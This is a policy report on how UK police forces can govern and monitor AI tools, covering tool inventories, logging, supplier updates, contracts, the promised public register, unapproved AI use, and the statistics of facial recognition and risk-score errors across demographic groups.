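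The approved use is hardest to write for general-purpose AI. An entry such as "Copilot, for drafting and summarising" covers both a routine email and a report that could restrict people's freedom. Jaffer (2026) reports in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* that the chief of West Midlands Police apologised to MPs for incorrect evidence about the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans. The chief attributed the error to Microsoft Copilot, which had invented one of the force's examples. If a force has a separate entry for each approved use, a reviewer can quickly see whether anyone has assessed Copilot for that kind of work.

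A force also needs a figure to compare the baseline with. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) advises forces to work out at the start how to measure performance and what "business-as-usual" looks like without the tool. A transcription tool that gets five words in a hundred wrong may still be an improvement if officers' own notes are worse. The force has to collect this figure before launch, because afterwards little work may be done without the tool.

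A reviewer may also want to know why the force chose the tool. The College of Policing recommends documenting all decisions, the alternatives considered, the ethics committee's advice and its effect, any trade-offs, and the main facts about the model and its data. If the force accepted a known weakness at launch, these records will show who accepted it and why.

### Linking each output to a decision

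The logs that data protection law requires can show who ran a search, but they don't have to show what the officer did with the result. The Surrey Police and Sussex Police policy requires "appropriate logging" for each tool but doesn't specify what the logs must contain. It lists logging among the security measures, and a log designed to detect intruders may be of little use for tracing a bad transcript.

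A monitoring log needs to record the time, the user, the case number, the version and settings, the output, what the user did with it, and who received it. Suppose an update on 3 March causes a transcription tool to start dropping the word "not", and the force notices on 20 May. With these records, staff can list every transcript from those eleven weeks and every prosecutor who received one. Without them, staff would have to check every interview from the period against its recording.

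A force that uses AI to produce text should keep the tool's draft as well as the final document. If it keeps only the final version, nobody can tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer who edited the draft. The College of Policing tells forces to check that the Crown Prosecution Service is content to receive AI-assisted documents. A reference number on each document would let a prosecutor ask for the matching log entry.

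Logging adds work for officers, who have to record whether they accepted, edited or rejected an output, and a busy officer may click "accepted" every time. The log also holds personal data, so it needs access controls and a deletion date of its own. For live facial recognition, a force can log each alert in full and only count the other people scanned, which avoids building a database of passers-by.

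### When the supplier changes the tool

An inventory soon goes out of date unless the operating body controls changes. The process has four steps:

1. **The supplier announces an update.** The notice should explain what will change and when, and whether the force can keep the old version while it tests the new one.
2. **The owner judges whether the update could alter results.** A new model, a new default setting or a different way of preparing images or sound could do so, while a new screen layout probably could not, unless it changes what staff notice. If the supplier won't explain the update, the owner should assume that it could.
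3. **The delivery team retests the tool.** It runs the old and new versions on the material it used for the baseline and compares the results, including for different groups of people.
4. **The owner accepts or refuses the update and records why.** If the owner accepts it, the new version gets its own baseline, and the team tells the staff who use the tool about any new weakness. If the owner refuses it, the old version stays in use or the tool stops.

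The Surrey Police and Sussex Police policy instructs staff to run models in parallel when introducing a tool, to see how outputs change. The same method works for updates. Comparing overall scores is not enough, because a new version can fix a hundred errors and introduce eighty new ones that may affect different people.

Suppliers of cloud software often move every customer to a new version on the same day, so the only way to refuse an update may be to switch the tool off. The owner can accept an urgent security fix at once and have the team test it within days, rather than testing it first, because waiting for a full test could leave case files exposed.

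AI tools sometimes change without notice. The two forces require an alert when someone makes an unauthorised or unexpected change to data in an AI system, but this may not catch a change that a supplier makes on its own servers. A simple precaution is to run the same small set of test inputs through the tool every week. If the outputs change more than they usually do, the owner has reason to call the supplier.

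The operating body's own changes need the same treatment. Staff may lower a match threshold, rewrite the instructions to a general-purpose model or connect a new source of data. A fault in a different system made the custody photographs at Police Scotland unusable, so the owner also needs to hear about changes to the systems that feed the tool. The College of Policing advises forces to identify connected systems, such as the police record systems Niche and Athena, before a trial. The inventory entry should include an up-to-date list of these systems.

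It would waste a lot of effort for all 43 forces to test every update separately. According to the factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, PoliceAI's laboratory will test and compare tools for all forces, but forces or other national services will mostly run them. A national test result applies to a force only if the force uses the version and settings that were tested, and it can't cover local problems such as poor cameras. Each tool's owner would still have to check the national result against the force's own entry for the tool and run a smaller local test.

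### What the contract has to secure

An operating body can't follow these steps if its contract gives the supplier control over the information they require. The Surrey Police and Sussex Police policy holds the forces ultimately responsible for a tool's outputs, even when another company built it. The policy tells staff to settle matters with the supplier including who owns the training data, who monitors the tool and "potential rights around requesting changes". It does not mention the force's right to test, access to logs or notice of updates. Without such notice, a force may not know that the supplier has changed the tool, which limits the value of a right to request changes.

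A contract should secure at least four things:

- **Notice of changes.** The supplier should give enough warning for a retest, and should declare any new AI feature. The College of Policing already suggests contracts that require every supplier to state whether a product contains AI.
- **Access to logs.** The force should receive them in a form its analysts can use, and should keep them after the contract ends. A defendant may challenge a case years later.
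- **The right to test.** The force, or an independent laboratory it chooses, should be able to test each version and share the results with regulators and other forces. After *Bridges*, a supplier's wish for confidentiality will not excuse a force that never checked for bias.
- **The right to stop.** The force should be able to suspend the tool without a penalty while it investigates. Surrey and Sussex require a tested way to halt an AI system's processing at once, which deals with the technical half of the problem. Unless the contract deals with the money, a manager may hesitate to use it.

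These terms matter most for ready-made products because, as the College of Policing warns, a force has less scope to modify such products if a problem such as bias appears. Often the force can only press the supplier for a fix or stop using the product.

A small force may find it hard to win such terms from a large technology company. National purchasing should help, because PoliceAI is to work with BlueLight Commercial, the police purchasing body, on national contracts and could negotiate the four rights for all forces at once. A regulator could support this by publishing model clauses. It could also ask to see the signed contract during an inspection, which would show fairly quickly whether a force can monitor its tool.

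### The promised public register

In January 2026 the government's Police Reform White Paper promised a public register of the AI that police forces use. A first version was due in autumn, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). No public sign of it had appeared by early December, although PoliceAI may have released something on its website with little publicity.

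The register is meant to explain what each tool does, why police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce those risks. It should also describe the checks forces made before using the tool. The plan does not mention versions, settings or results after launch. A resident could learn from the register that the local force uses a tool, but not whether it still works as well as it did at launch. Even a complete register would therefore not replace a force's own inventory. It would also not cover prosecutors, prisons or courts.

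Whether forces must complete the register is in dispute. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the government "expects" every chief constable to complete it and "will act" if one does not. Statewatch concludes from this wording that completion will not be compulsory. That seems legally right, since no statute requires it. The Home Office has some leverage because it funds many of the tools, but it hasn't explained what action it would take.

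An expectation may not be enough. In 2023 all 43 forces signed up to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's existing template for describing such tools to the public. On 2 December 2026 Anna Cardoso of Liberty told a London Assembly committee that adoption was very low, as Jaffer reported. Cardoso also said that freedom of information requests were not producing enough information about how police use AI.

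The other dispute is over what forces may leave out of the register. In June the government was still developing a disclosure policy, which it expected to align with the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch warns that forces could then withhold information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security, which would leave the register incomplete.

Forces have a fair case for withholding some details. Publishing the exact weaknesses of a tool that detects child abuse images, for example, could help offenders avoid it. Leaving out the tool altogether is much harder to justify, especially for commercial reasons. Under freedom of information law, a public body that relies on most of these exemptions must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. The government has not made clear whether forces would have to do this for each entry. One workable answer is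 for forces to give regulators the full entry and publish a shorter one that marks anything withheld.

Some MPs are calling for a legal duty to publish details of all predictive, profiling and risk prediction systems, and to notify anyone whose data those systems process. Their motion, on the UK Parliament website, expresses an opinion and doesn't change the law. The Home Affairs Committee is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027 on how police forces are adopting AI and what governance they need, so it could press for an answer on the register.

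### AI use that nobody approved

An inventory covers only the tools that someone has reported, so it can miss "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use at work without their organisation's approval. For example, if an officer pastes a case summary into a free chatbot on a personal phone, the force has no record of the version used, no log of the exchange and no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote part of the file.

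There is little guidance on shadow AI in policing, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026), a retired public safety lieutenant, reports searching for American guidance in November 2026 and finding no statewide or federal rule for police. The FBI's current security policy for criminal justice data mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage on detecting malicious software. New Jersey, New York and Washington warn state employees about putting sensitive data into public AI tools, but none of them wrote that guidance for police. The search may have missed some rules, especially unpublished internal police rules.

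Handlogten found rules at two state police agencies. The Washington State Patrol bars AI applications on its own devices unless it has authorised them, but this rule doesn't clearly cover personal phones. Illinois State Police bar staff from entering criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system. The Illinois rule suits the problem better because it applies to the data, whatever device the officer uses.

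Surrey Police and Sussex Police also base their rules on data and purpose. Staff need consultation, a risk assessment and sign-off before they put personal, operational or sensitive police data into a chatbot, or use one for documents that may enter the criminal justice system. They must work through a flowchart before using a language model, and Microsoft's tools, such as Copilot, are the first choice. Because most police work involves personal data, an officer writing a statement may find that these rules rule out even the approved tool. PoliceAI lists Copilot safeguards among its first-year work, which suggests that forces do not yet have an agreed national approach.

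A ban may lead staff to hide this kind of use, since they still have the same paperwork and now have a reason not to mention how they did it. Managers can also keep planning for AI despite a ban. *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026) reports on records showing that police and city staff in Portland, Oregon, had met for months to prepare for AI that the city prohibits. Those meetings are evidence of planning rather than use, but an inspector who relied on the ban would not have known to ask about them.

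An operating body can look for unapproved use in three ways, and each misses something that the others may find:

- **Network records.** IT staff can search the force's web records for visits to known AI services and count them by team. The records won't include a personal phone on a mobile network, and a visit alone doesn't show what the officer typed.
- **Staff surveys.** An anonymous survey can reach the phones. It should ask about tasks ("Have you used any software to summarise a statement?"), because some people don't think of a writing assistant as AI. Some staff will still not admit to it.
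- **New features in existing software.** A supplier may add a "summarise" button to a records system the force bought years ago, so staff could be using AI without having broken any rule. The College of Policing advises forces to look for AI in products that suppliers have not labelled as such. Surrey and Sussex give staff a list of questions to help, such as whether the software predicts risks or translates language. The delivery team can ask these questions again at each update and keep new AI features switched off until an owner has approved them.

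Staff are more likely to be honest if the force first asks what they needed the tool for and keeps discipline for serious or deliberate misuse. Leniency could not cover conduct like that alleged in Derbyshire, where, Statewatch reported, an officer is accused of using generative AI to create evidence. For ordinary shortcuts, the force can either approve the use, assign it an owner and add it to the inventory, or stop it and offer staff another way to do the work. Either way, someone has to find out which case files already contain the tool's output, and without a log the force will depend largely on what its officers remember and are willing to say.

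## Measuring errors and differences between groups in facial recognition

A force with a good inventory knows which facial recognition software it runs, including the version and match threshold. It can then measure how often the software is wrong. An error count needs a denominator, because ten false matches could come from a hundred searches or from a million. The same tool can look excellent or useless depending on which denominator the force uses.

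### Two rates for searching a database

Testers of retrospective facial recognition measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR) on searches for people who are in the database, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) on searches for people who are not.

TPIR = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

FPIR = searches that return anyone above the match threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

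Suppose a tester runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. The software finds the right person in 950 of the first set, so the TPIR is 95% and the other 50 searches are misses. It returns somebody in 30 of the second set, so the FPIR is 3%. A search that returns one wrong face counts the same toward the FPIR as one that returns twenty.

Both rates fall when the match threshold rises. They also depend on the size of the database, because every extra image is another chance of an accidental resemblance. Computer Weekly reported that in the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the live system, the risk of a false match fell from one in 6,000 to one in 60,000 with a smaller watchlist. An error rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the threshold and the database size.

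A force can't calculate either rate from its everyday searches, because it doesn't know whether the stranger in a CCTV image is in the database. If the software returns nobody, that could be a correct answer or a miss. Testers avoid this problem by searching for people whose identity they already know.

### Two more measures for live cameras

A force using a live system can count false alerts per face scanned. Almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist, so this figure is close to the FPIR, and it measures an ordinary passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. The force also needs false alerts as a share of all alerts, which tells an officer deciding whether to stop someone how likely the alert is to be wrong.

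By June 2026, cameras in the British Transport Police trial at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was therefore below 1 in 330,000 faces scanned, even though the only alert was false.

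| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 1 ÷ 330,000 | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

The Metropolitan Police had the same rate of false alerts per face, 0.0003%, in 2024–25. But according to POST, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, so only about 0.5% were false.

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the camera. Suppose 100,000 people walk by a camera that wrongly flags one in 50,000 of them and catches 90% of those on the watchlist. It will produce about two false alerts. If 20 wanted people pass, it will also produce 18 correct alerts, so one alert in ten is false. If only two wanted people pass, about half the alerts from the same software are false.

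One alert is too few to make a figure of 100% reliable. But the trial continued, and Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it scanned more than 500,000 faces in total and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The Croydon cameras scanned a similar number of faces and also produced one false alert, yet police there arrested more than 170 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Perhaps few wanted people used the stations, or perhaps the cameras missed them. Counts of alerts can't show which explanation is right because they leave out misses.

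The counts have two other weaknesses. The number of faces scanned can exceed the number of people, since a commuter who passes the camera twice a day is counted twice. And an alert is only known to be correct if someone checks. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) handles the second problem well by separating confirmed results from unconfirmed ones. Six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 produced 55 alerts. The force recorded 52 as confirmed true, three as true but unconfirmed, and none as false. If those three were wrong, about 5% of the alerts would be false instead of none.

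### The test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) contains the most detailed public measurements of a British police system. The Home Office commissioned the test, which covered the Cognitec software that police forces use to search the Police National Database.

The test used photographs of 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the under-18s in the Police Cadets. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Each had a custody-style photograph in the reference database. Most of the search images were less formal: smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, ordinary camera photographs and selfies. To enlarge the database, the laboratory added roughly 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, divided about equally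 between men and women of the three main ethnic groups.

The laboratory ran 3,513 "mated" searches, where the database contained a reference image of the person, and 3,914 "non-mated" searches, where it did not. With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the mated searches and second in two, and it could not process the remaining image. That is nearly perfect, but without a threshold the software also returns a list of wrong people whenever the right person is not in the database.

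At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell to 91.9%. At 0.8, the TPIR was 99.0% and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.7%. At 0.7, the software found almost everyone, but it also returned a match in about a third of the searches for people who were not in the database.

The averages conceal large differences between groups:

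| Group | TPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White female | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White male | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Asian female | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian male | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black female | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
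| Black male | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, almost one in ten searches using a Black woman's photograph returned the wrong person, compared with about one in 2,500 for White subjects. The FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. At 0.9, no group had any false positives, but the software missed 17% of Black men. Raising the threshold therefore changed both the type of error and the group most affected.

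The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a TPIR of over 99% at the setting police use. This rules out 0.9, so the figures in the last column are more relevant. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had lobbied over the setting. It also reports that the Home Office's own tests had already found in 2022 that false positives were more common among women than men and that performance varied across racial groups.

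### What counts as equitable, and what the laboratory could not measure

The laboratory accepts three grounds for considering a system equitable:

1. Performance does not vary between groups, for example because the chosen threshold produces no false positives.
2. Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
3. Performance varies, but the variation makes no practical difference to people in real use.

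The example under the first ground covers only false positives. The software had none at 0.9, but it found 98% of Asian subjects and only 87% of Black subjects. The second ground is the weakest, because a small test can fail to detect a real difference. The third is closest to what a regulator cares about, but it requires a judgement about consequences that is hard to make in a laboratory.

The laboratory pointed out that a false positive in a retrospective search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search image. Whether that person becomes a suspect depends partly on the trained operators who compare the faces afterwards. The Home Office relies on these operators as a safeguard, but the test didn't cover their work. A force could measure how well the safeguard works by recording how often operators reject the software's candidates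 and how often the candidates they accept later turn out to be wrong.

The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the one police use. Police can search approximately 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office, so the same threshold would probably produce many more false positives than in the test. The test images were of good quality, with the face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police searches can involve much poorer images, such as blurred CCTV frames.

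The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people searched for. The laboratory tested equal proportions of each group, then calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.7 if the searches followed the pattern of police arrests. The chance that a non-mated search returned anybody fell from 34% to 13% because more of the searches were for White men. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests in this calculation but 9% of the wrong top matches, while White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong top matches. A force that published only the 13% would appear to have better software than the laboratory tested, even though the error rate for each group was the same.

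The laboratory's work remains useful because it is the only one of these sources in which someone knew the right answer to every search. But a force still has to find out how the software performs under its own conditions.

### How much a clean record proves

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that Sussex Police called its live facial recognition system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, none of them false. That record is good, but the sample is small. A system that averaged one false alert in a hundred would still have a better than even chance of producing 61 correct alerts in a row.

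If a police force finds no errors in n independent checks, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

| Clean record | Number of checks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in Sussex | 61 | 4.9% of alerts |
| Faces scanned in Sussex | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 faces |
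| Non-mated searches in the laboratory at 0.9 | 3,914 | 0.08% of searches |
| People behind those searches | 401 | 0.7% of people |
| Black female subjects among them | 60 | 5% of people |

The last three rows describe the same test. The rule assumes that the checks are independent, but the laboratory ran about ten searches per person, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will often resemble that stranger in the next. A cautious analyst therefore counts people rather than searches. At 0.8, there were probably about 590 non-mated searches for Black women. If these had been independent, the margin of uncertainty around the 9.9% would have been about half what the laboratory reported. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

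Comparing two groups takes far more data than checking one. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of cases needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The force accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist, known as 80% power. To tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, the force needs 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases in each group.

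Most forces fall far short of that. South Wales Police used its phone app to scan 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, and 24% of the people it selected, or about 65, were from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). At this pace the force would need more than 17 years to collect 1,140 cases from all ethnic minorities combined, and longer for any single group.

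Live cameras scan many more people, but their errors are much rarer. A police force would need to scan about 141,000 faces per group to distinguish a false alert rate of one in 6,000 from one in 3,000, and it would have to know the group of every person who walked past.

### What a small force can do

The quickest remedy is to pool data. If Greater Manchester and Sussex combined the 55 and 61 alerts described above, and the three unconfirmed ones proved correct, the upper bound on false alerts would fall to about 2.6%. But pooling makes sense only where the software version, threshold, kind of location and watchlist size are similar. Watchlist size ranged from 2,734 to 9,361 in Greater Manchester's six deployments alone. Each force's results should stay identifiable, because a good national average could otherwise hide poor results from a force with bad cameras.

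A regulator could make deployment records much easier to pool by prescribing one format for them. Manchester's register already has most of what is needed: watchlist size, faces seen, confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, and outcomes. It has no column for ethnicity or software version.

Staged tests can measure how many people the system misses, which routine records leave out. The force puts volunteers on a test watchlist, has them walk past the cameras among the ordinary crowd, and counts how many set off an alert. The volunteers can give their own ethnicity, age and gender. To tell a 90% detection rate from an 80% one, a force would need about 200 volunteers per group, which several forces could manage together. Sending the same 20 people past ten times each would be cheaper but much less informative.

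Tests with volunteers on a street are little help in measuring false alerts, which are too rare. Running stored images through the software in bulk, as the laboratory did, works better. PoliceAI's laboratory could do this once on behalf of all forces that use the same software.

The slowest method is to accumulate evidence over time. Sussex had 61 alerts in three months, so it would need about 15 months to reach 300. If none of those alerts were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%. If the supplier replaces the software in the meantime, the force has to restart the count, though it can still use the older results to decide where to look first.

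### When the ethnicity data are missing

As *Bridges* showed, a force doesn't know the ethnic make-up of the crowd its live cameras scan. It could post observers to estimate it during a sample of deployments, without identifying anyone. Observers will make mistakes, and an officer's impression of someone's ethnicity is not the same as the person's own description, which the National Physical Laboratory used. The force should record which kind of data it has and avoid mixing the two in one comparison.

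In retrospective searches, the force may learn a person's ethnicity only after identifying them. The missing cases are then likely to be the difficult ones, and leaving them out can hide the problem. Take an invented force that reviews 2,000 searches:

| Recorded ethnicity | Searches | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Black | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Not recorded | 500 | 20 | 4% |

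The two groups have the same error rate in the recorded cases, but the force can't claim equal performance from these records. Suppose that all 20 errors in the last row involved Black people and that the other 480 searches involved White people. The rates would then be 5.8% for Black people and 1.4% for White people. If the reverse were true, the rates would be 3.9% for White people and 1.0% for Black people. Both are extreme cases, and the truth is probably in between. The doubled error rate in the last row is a reason for the force to fill in as many of the gaps as it can.

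Software that guesses ethnicity from faces or names would fill in missing ethnicity data quickly, but its errors might well differ between groups. It would be better to follow up a random sample of the missing cases thoroughly. In any case, the force should publish the share of missing data next to the result.

### Many comparisons and repeated looks

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. That threshold carries a 5% risk of a false alarm for one comparison, and a 64% risk of at least one false alarm across 20 independent comparisons. A delivery team that checks enough combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and location will therefore almost certainly get at least one false alarm.

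One correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the 0.05 significance cut-off by the number of comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory decided it didn't need such corrections, noting that they make it easier to overlook real differences. The correction would not have changed its most important findings. It made 12 main comparisons, which would lower the cut-off to about 0.004, and the ethnic gap in false positives and the gap between Black women and Black men both had p-values below 0.001. The overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) and the difference in true positive identification rate (TPIR) between White and Black subjects at a threshold of 0.9 (p = 0.033) would no longer be statistically significant.

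A force should still keep the weaker results. It should name a few main comparisons before it looks at the data, and treat any other striking difference as a reason to test again on new cases. The main comparisons should include some combined groups, such as Black women, who had by far the highest FPIR in the laboratory's test. A team that compared only women with men, or only ethnic groups with each other, would have seen much smaller differences.

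Monitoring also means repeatedly testing the same growing set of data, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. A team that tests its accumulated results every quarter, with the usual 5% cut-off, has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm over the year. With ten tests, the chance is about 19%. To keep the yearly risk at 5% with four tests, the team can use a stricter cut-off of about 1.8% each time. It must not keep testing until it gets a result it likes and then stop. A single serious error, such as a wrongful arrest, needs immediate attention, without waiting for these calculations.

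### Does "no significant difference" mean a system is fair?

Police forces and ministers often answer concerns about bias by saying that tests found no statistically significant difference between groups. Testing for significance is reasonable because chance alone will always produce some gap, and a force can't investigate every one. But a test can miss a real difference if it is too small.

In 2024–25, eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. But a real difference is likely to go undetected in a very small sample, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that there is no difference.

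In this case even ten alerts may be enough to cause concern. That depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the cameras don't record. If half were, eight or more of the ten alerts would be for Black people by chance about one time in 18. If 30% were, this would happen about one time in 600. On this simple comparison, the imbalance is unremarkable only if close to half the people scanned were Black. The force may have used a different comparison, and the cause may be the watchlist rather than the algorithm. Wrong matches mostly occur between people of the same group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. Those passers-by are wrongly flagged whatever the cause, and the ICO expects forces to test routinely for bias from both the watchlist and the technology.

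The laboratory's 2023 test of the live system led to a similar dispute. Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised the UK government and the UN on facial recognition, argued that the results did not support the Metropolitan Police's claims that the system was unbiased. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that significantly more Black subjects had false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. The difference was not significant at 0.6, the threshold police used. A higher threshold reduces the harm, but it also leaves the tester with fewer errors to compare, so a bias could persist and become harder to detect.

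In the 2025 test of the database software, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women and men. The pattern was the same at 0.8, but the differences were larger. The laboratory judged the variation at 0.85 too small to assess as statistically significant. It would be odd to conclude from this that the software was biased at 0.8 but fair at 0.85.

Ministers' claims about the replacement algorithm need the same care. The Home Office has described it as without bias, but its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's results says only that the algorithm has settings "at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance". The department also promises to monitor how equitable the service is in use, which would be unnecessary if the test had settled the question.

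A more informative report gives the size of the gap and the range of values that fit the data. At 0.9, the database software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.051). Reporting this as "no difference" would be misleading, because the data fit anything from no gap to one of about 14 percentage points.

To show that facial recognition has similar error rates for two groups, a force has to decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If both groups have an error rate of about 2%, ruling out a gap of one percentage point takes roughly 3,400 cases per group. Few forces could collect that many alone, and no British rule sets a tolerable gap. A regulator could set one nationally. Until it does, it can at least ask any force that reports no significant difference how large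 a difference its data could have detected. If one group's error rate could be three times another's without the force detecting it, the force has not yet usefully tested for bias.

Even if error rates were equal, a group that officers scan more often would experience more false matches. Bot Mutiny reported that in South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned by phone, but about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested. With 271 scans, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. The force has said that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach. Better software would not change these figures, because officers choose whom to scan before they use the software.

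## Monitoring risk scores when the true outcome is hidden

The National Physical Laboratory could measure face matching because it knew who was in every photograph. A risk score is harder to check because it estimates something that hasn't happened yet. An operating body has to wait months or years before it can compare the score with what the person did. Even then, the only evidence is a police or court record, and staff have usually acted on the score in a way that changed the outcome.

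### Late, incomplete and altered outcomes

The delay can last years. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) checked the Ministry of Justice's reoffending tools on 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. It followed each person for two years, then allowed about two more for the courts to deal with any charges. The conviction data were taken in November 2022, and the results were published in 2024. If a tool had started to go wrong in 2019, staff could have relied on it for five years before anyone noticed.

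The records also miss a lot of offending. The ministry counts only "proven reoffending", meaning a conviction or formal caution, and the US federal prison system mainly counts new arrests. Suppose 40% of the people in two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts those rates will look perfectly accurate, while one that correctly predicts 40% for both groups will look badly wrong.

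This is a realistic worry. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the chance of a crime coming to police attention varies significantly with race, sex and age.

Finally, acting on the score changes the outcome. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that 60 in 100 people with a high score would reoffend without close supervision, and supervision brings this down to 40. The tool now appears to overpredict by 20 percentage points. If the supplier retrains it on these records, similar people will get lower scores and less supervision, and their reoffending may well go back up.

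### The people whose outcome nobody sees

Detention is the extreme case because it leaves no outcome to observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "label" is the outcome a tester needs for each person, and the labels are selective because an earlier decision determined who has one.

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people after arrest. It rates 200 as high risk and predicts that 60% of them would reoffend if released. The police or courts detain all 200. The other 800 are released, and 160 of them reoffend. The table compares two possibilities for what the 200 detained people would have done if released.

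| | 60% would have reoffended | 25% would have reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Detained people who would have reoffended | 120 | 50 |
| Detained people who would not have | 80 | 150 |
| Share of all would-be reoffenders whom the tool rated high | 43% | 24% |
| Reoffending in the records | 160 of 800 | 160 of 800 |

The operating body can see only the last row, which is the same in both cases. The records show that the tool missed 160 people, but not whether it led to the needless detention of 80 people or 150, so the visible errors all suggest detaining more people.

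Staff sometimes release people the tool scored as high-risk, against its advice, so a few outcomes are known for that group. But staff presumably had a reason to release them, such as a stable home that the score left out, so they may be safer than the high-risk people who were held.

### How patrols can create their own evidence

Predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen, has a similar problem. Police find some offences only because they are there when the offences happen. If the software sends patrols to a district, the patrols record more offences there, and the higher count can lead the software to send more patrols.

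Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in one and 40 in the other. A patrol finds ten offences a week wherever it goes. If the force always sends it to the district with more records, after ten weeks the totals are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. If the force divides patrol time in proportion to the records, the totals are 120 and 80. The first district's share stays at 60%, so the original error persists but doesn't grow.

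Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added extra recorded crimes in the places the algorithm chose, its forecasts concentrated further on those places.

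*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which a small real difference in crime between two areas could eventually draw nearly all the patrols to one of them. Reports from the public slowed this down but did not stop it. The paper's correction gives less weight to offences that patrols discover in heavily patrolled areas.

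Defenders of the software replied that police mostly used it for burglary and car crime, which victims report themselves. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) also reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol, but the trial is still better evidence than a simulation of what happened in that city. However, the analysts also worked from police records, so their choices and the software's could have shared the same bias, and a short trial might not reveal a feedback loop that builds up over years.

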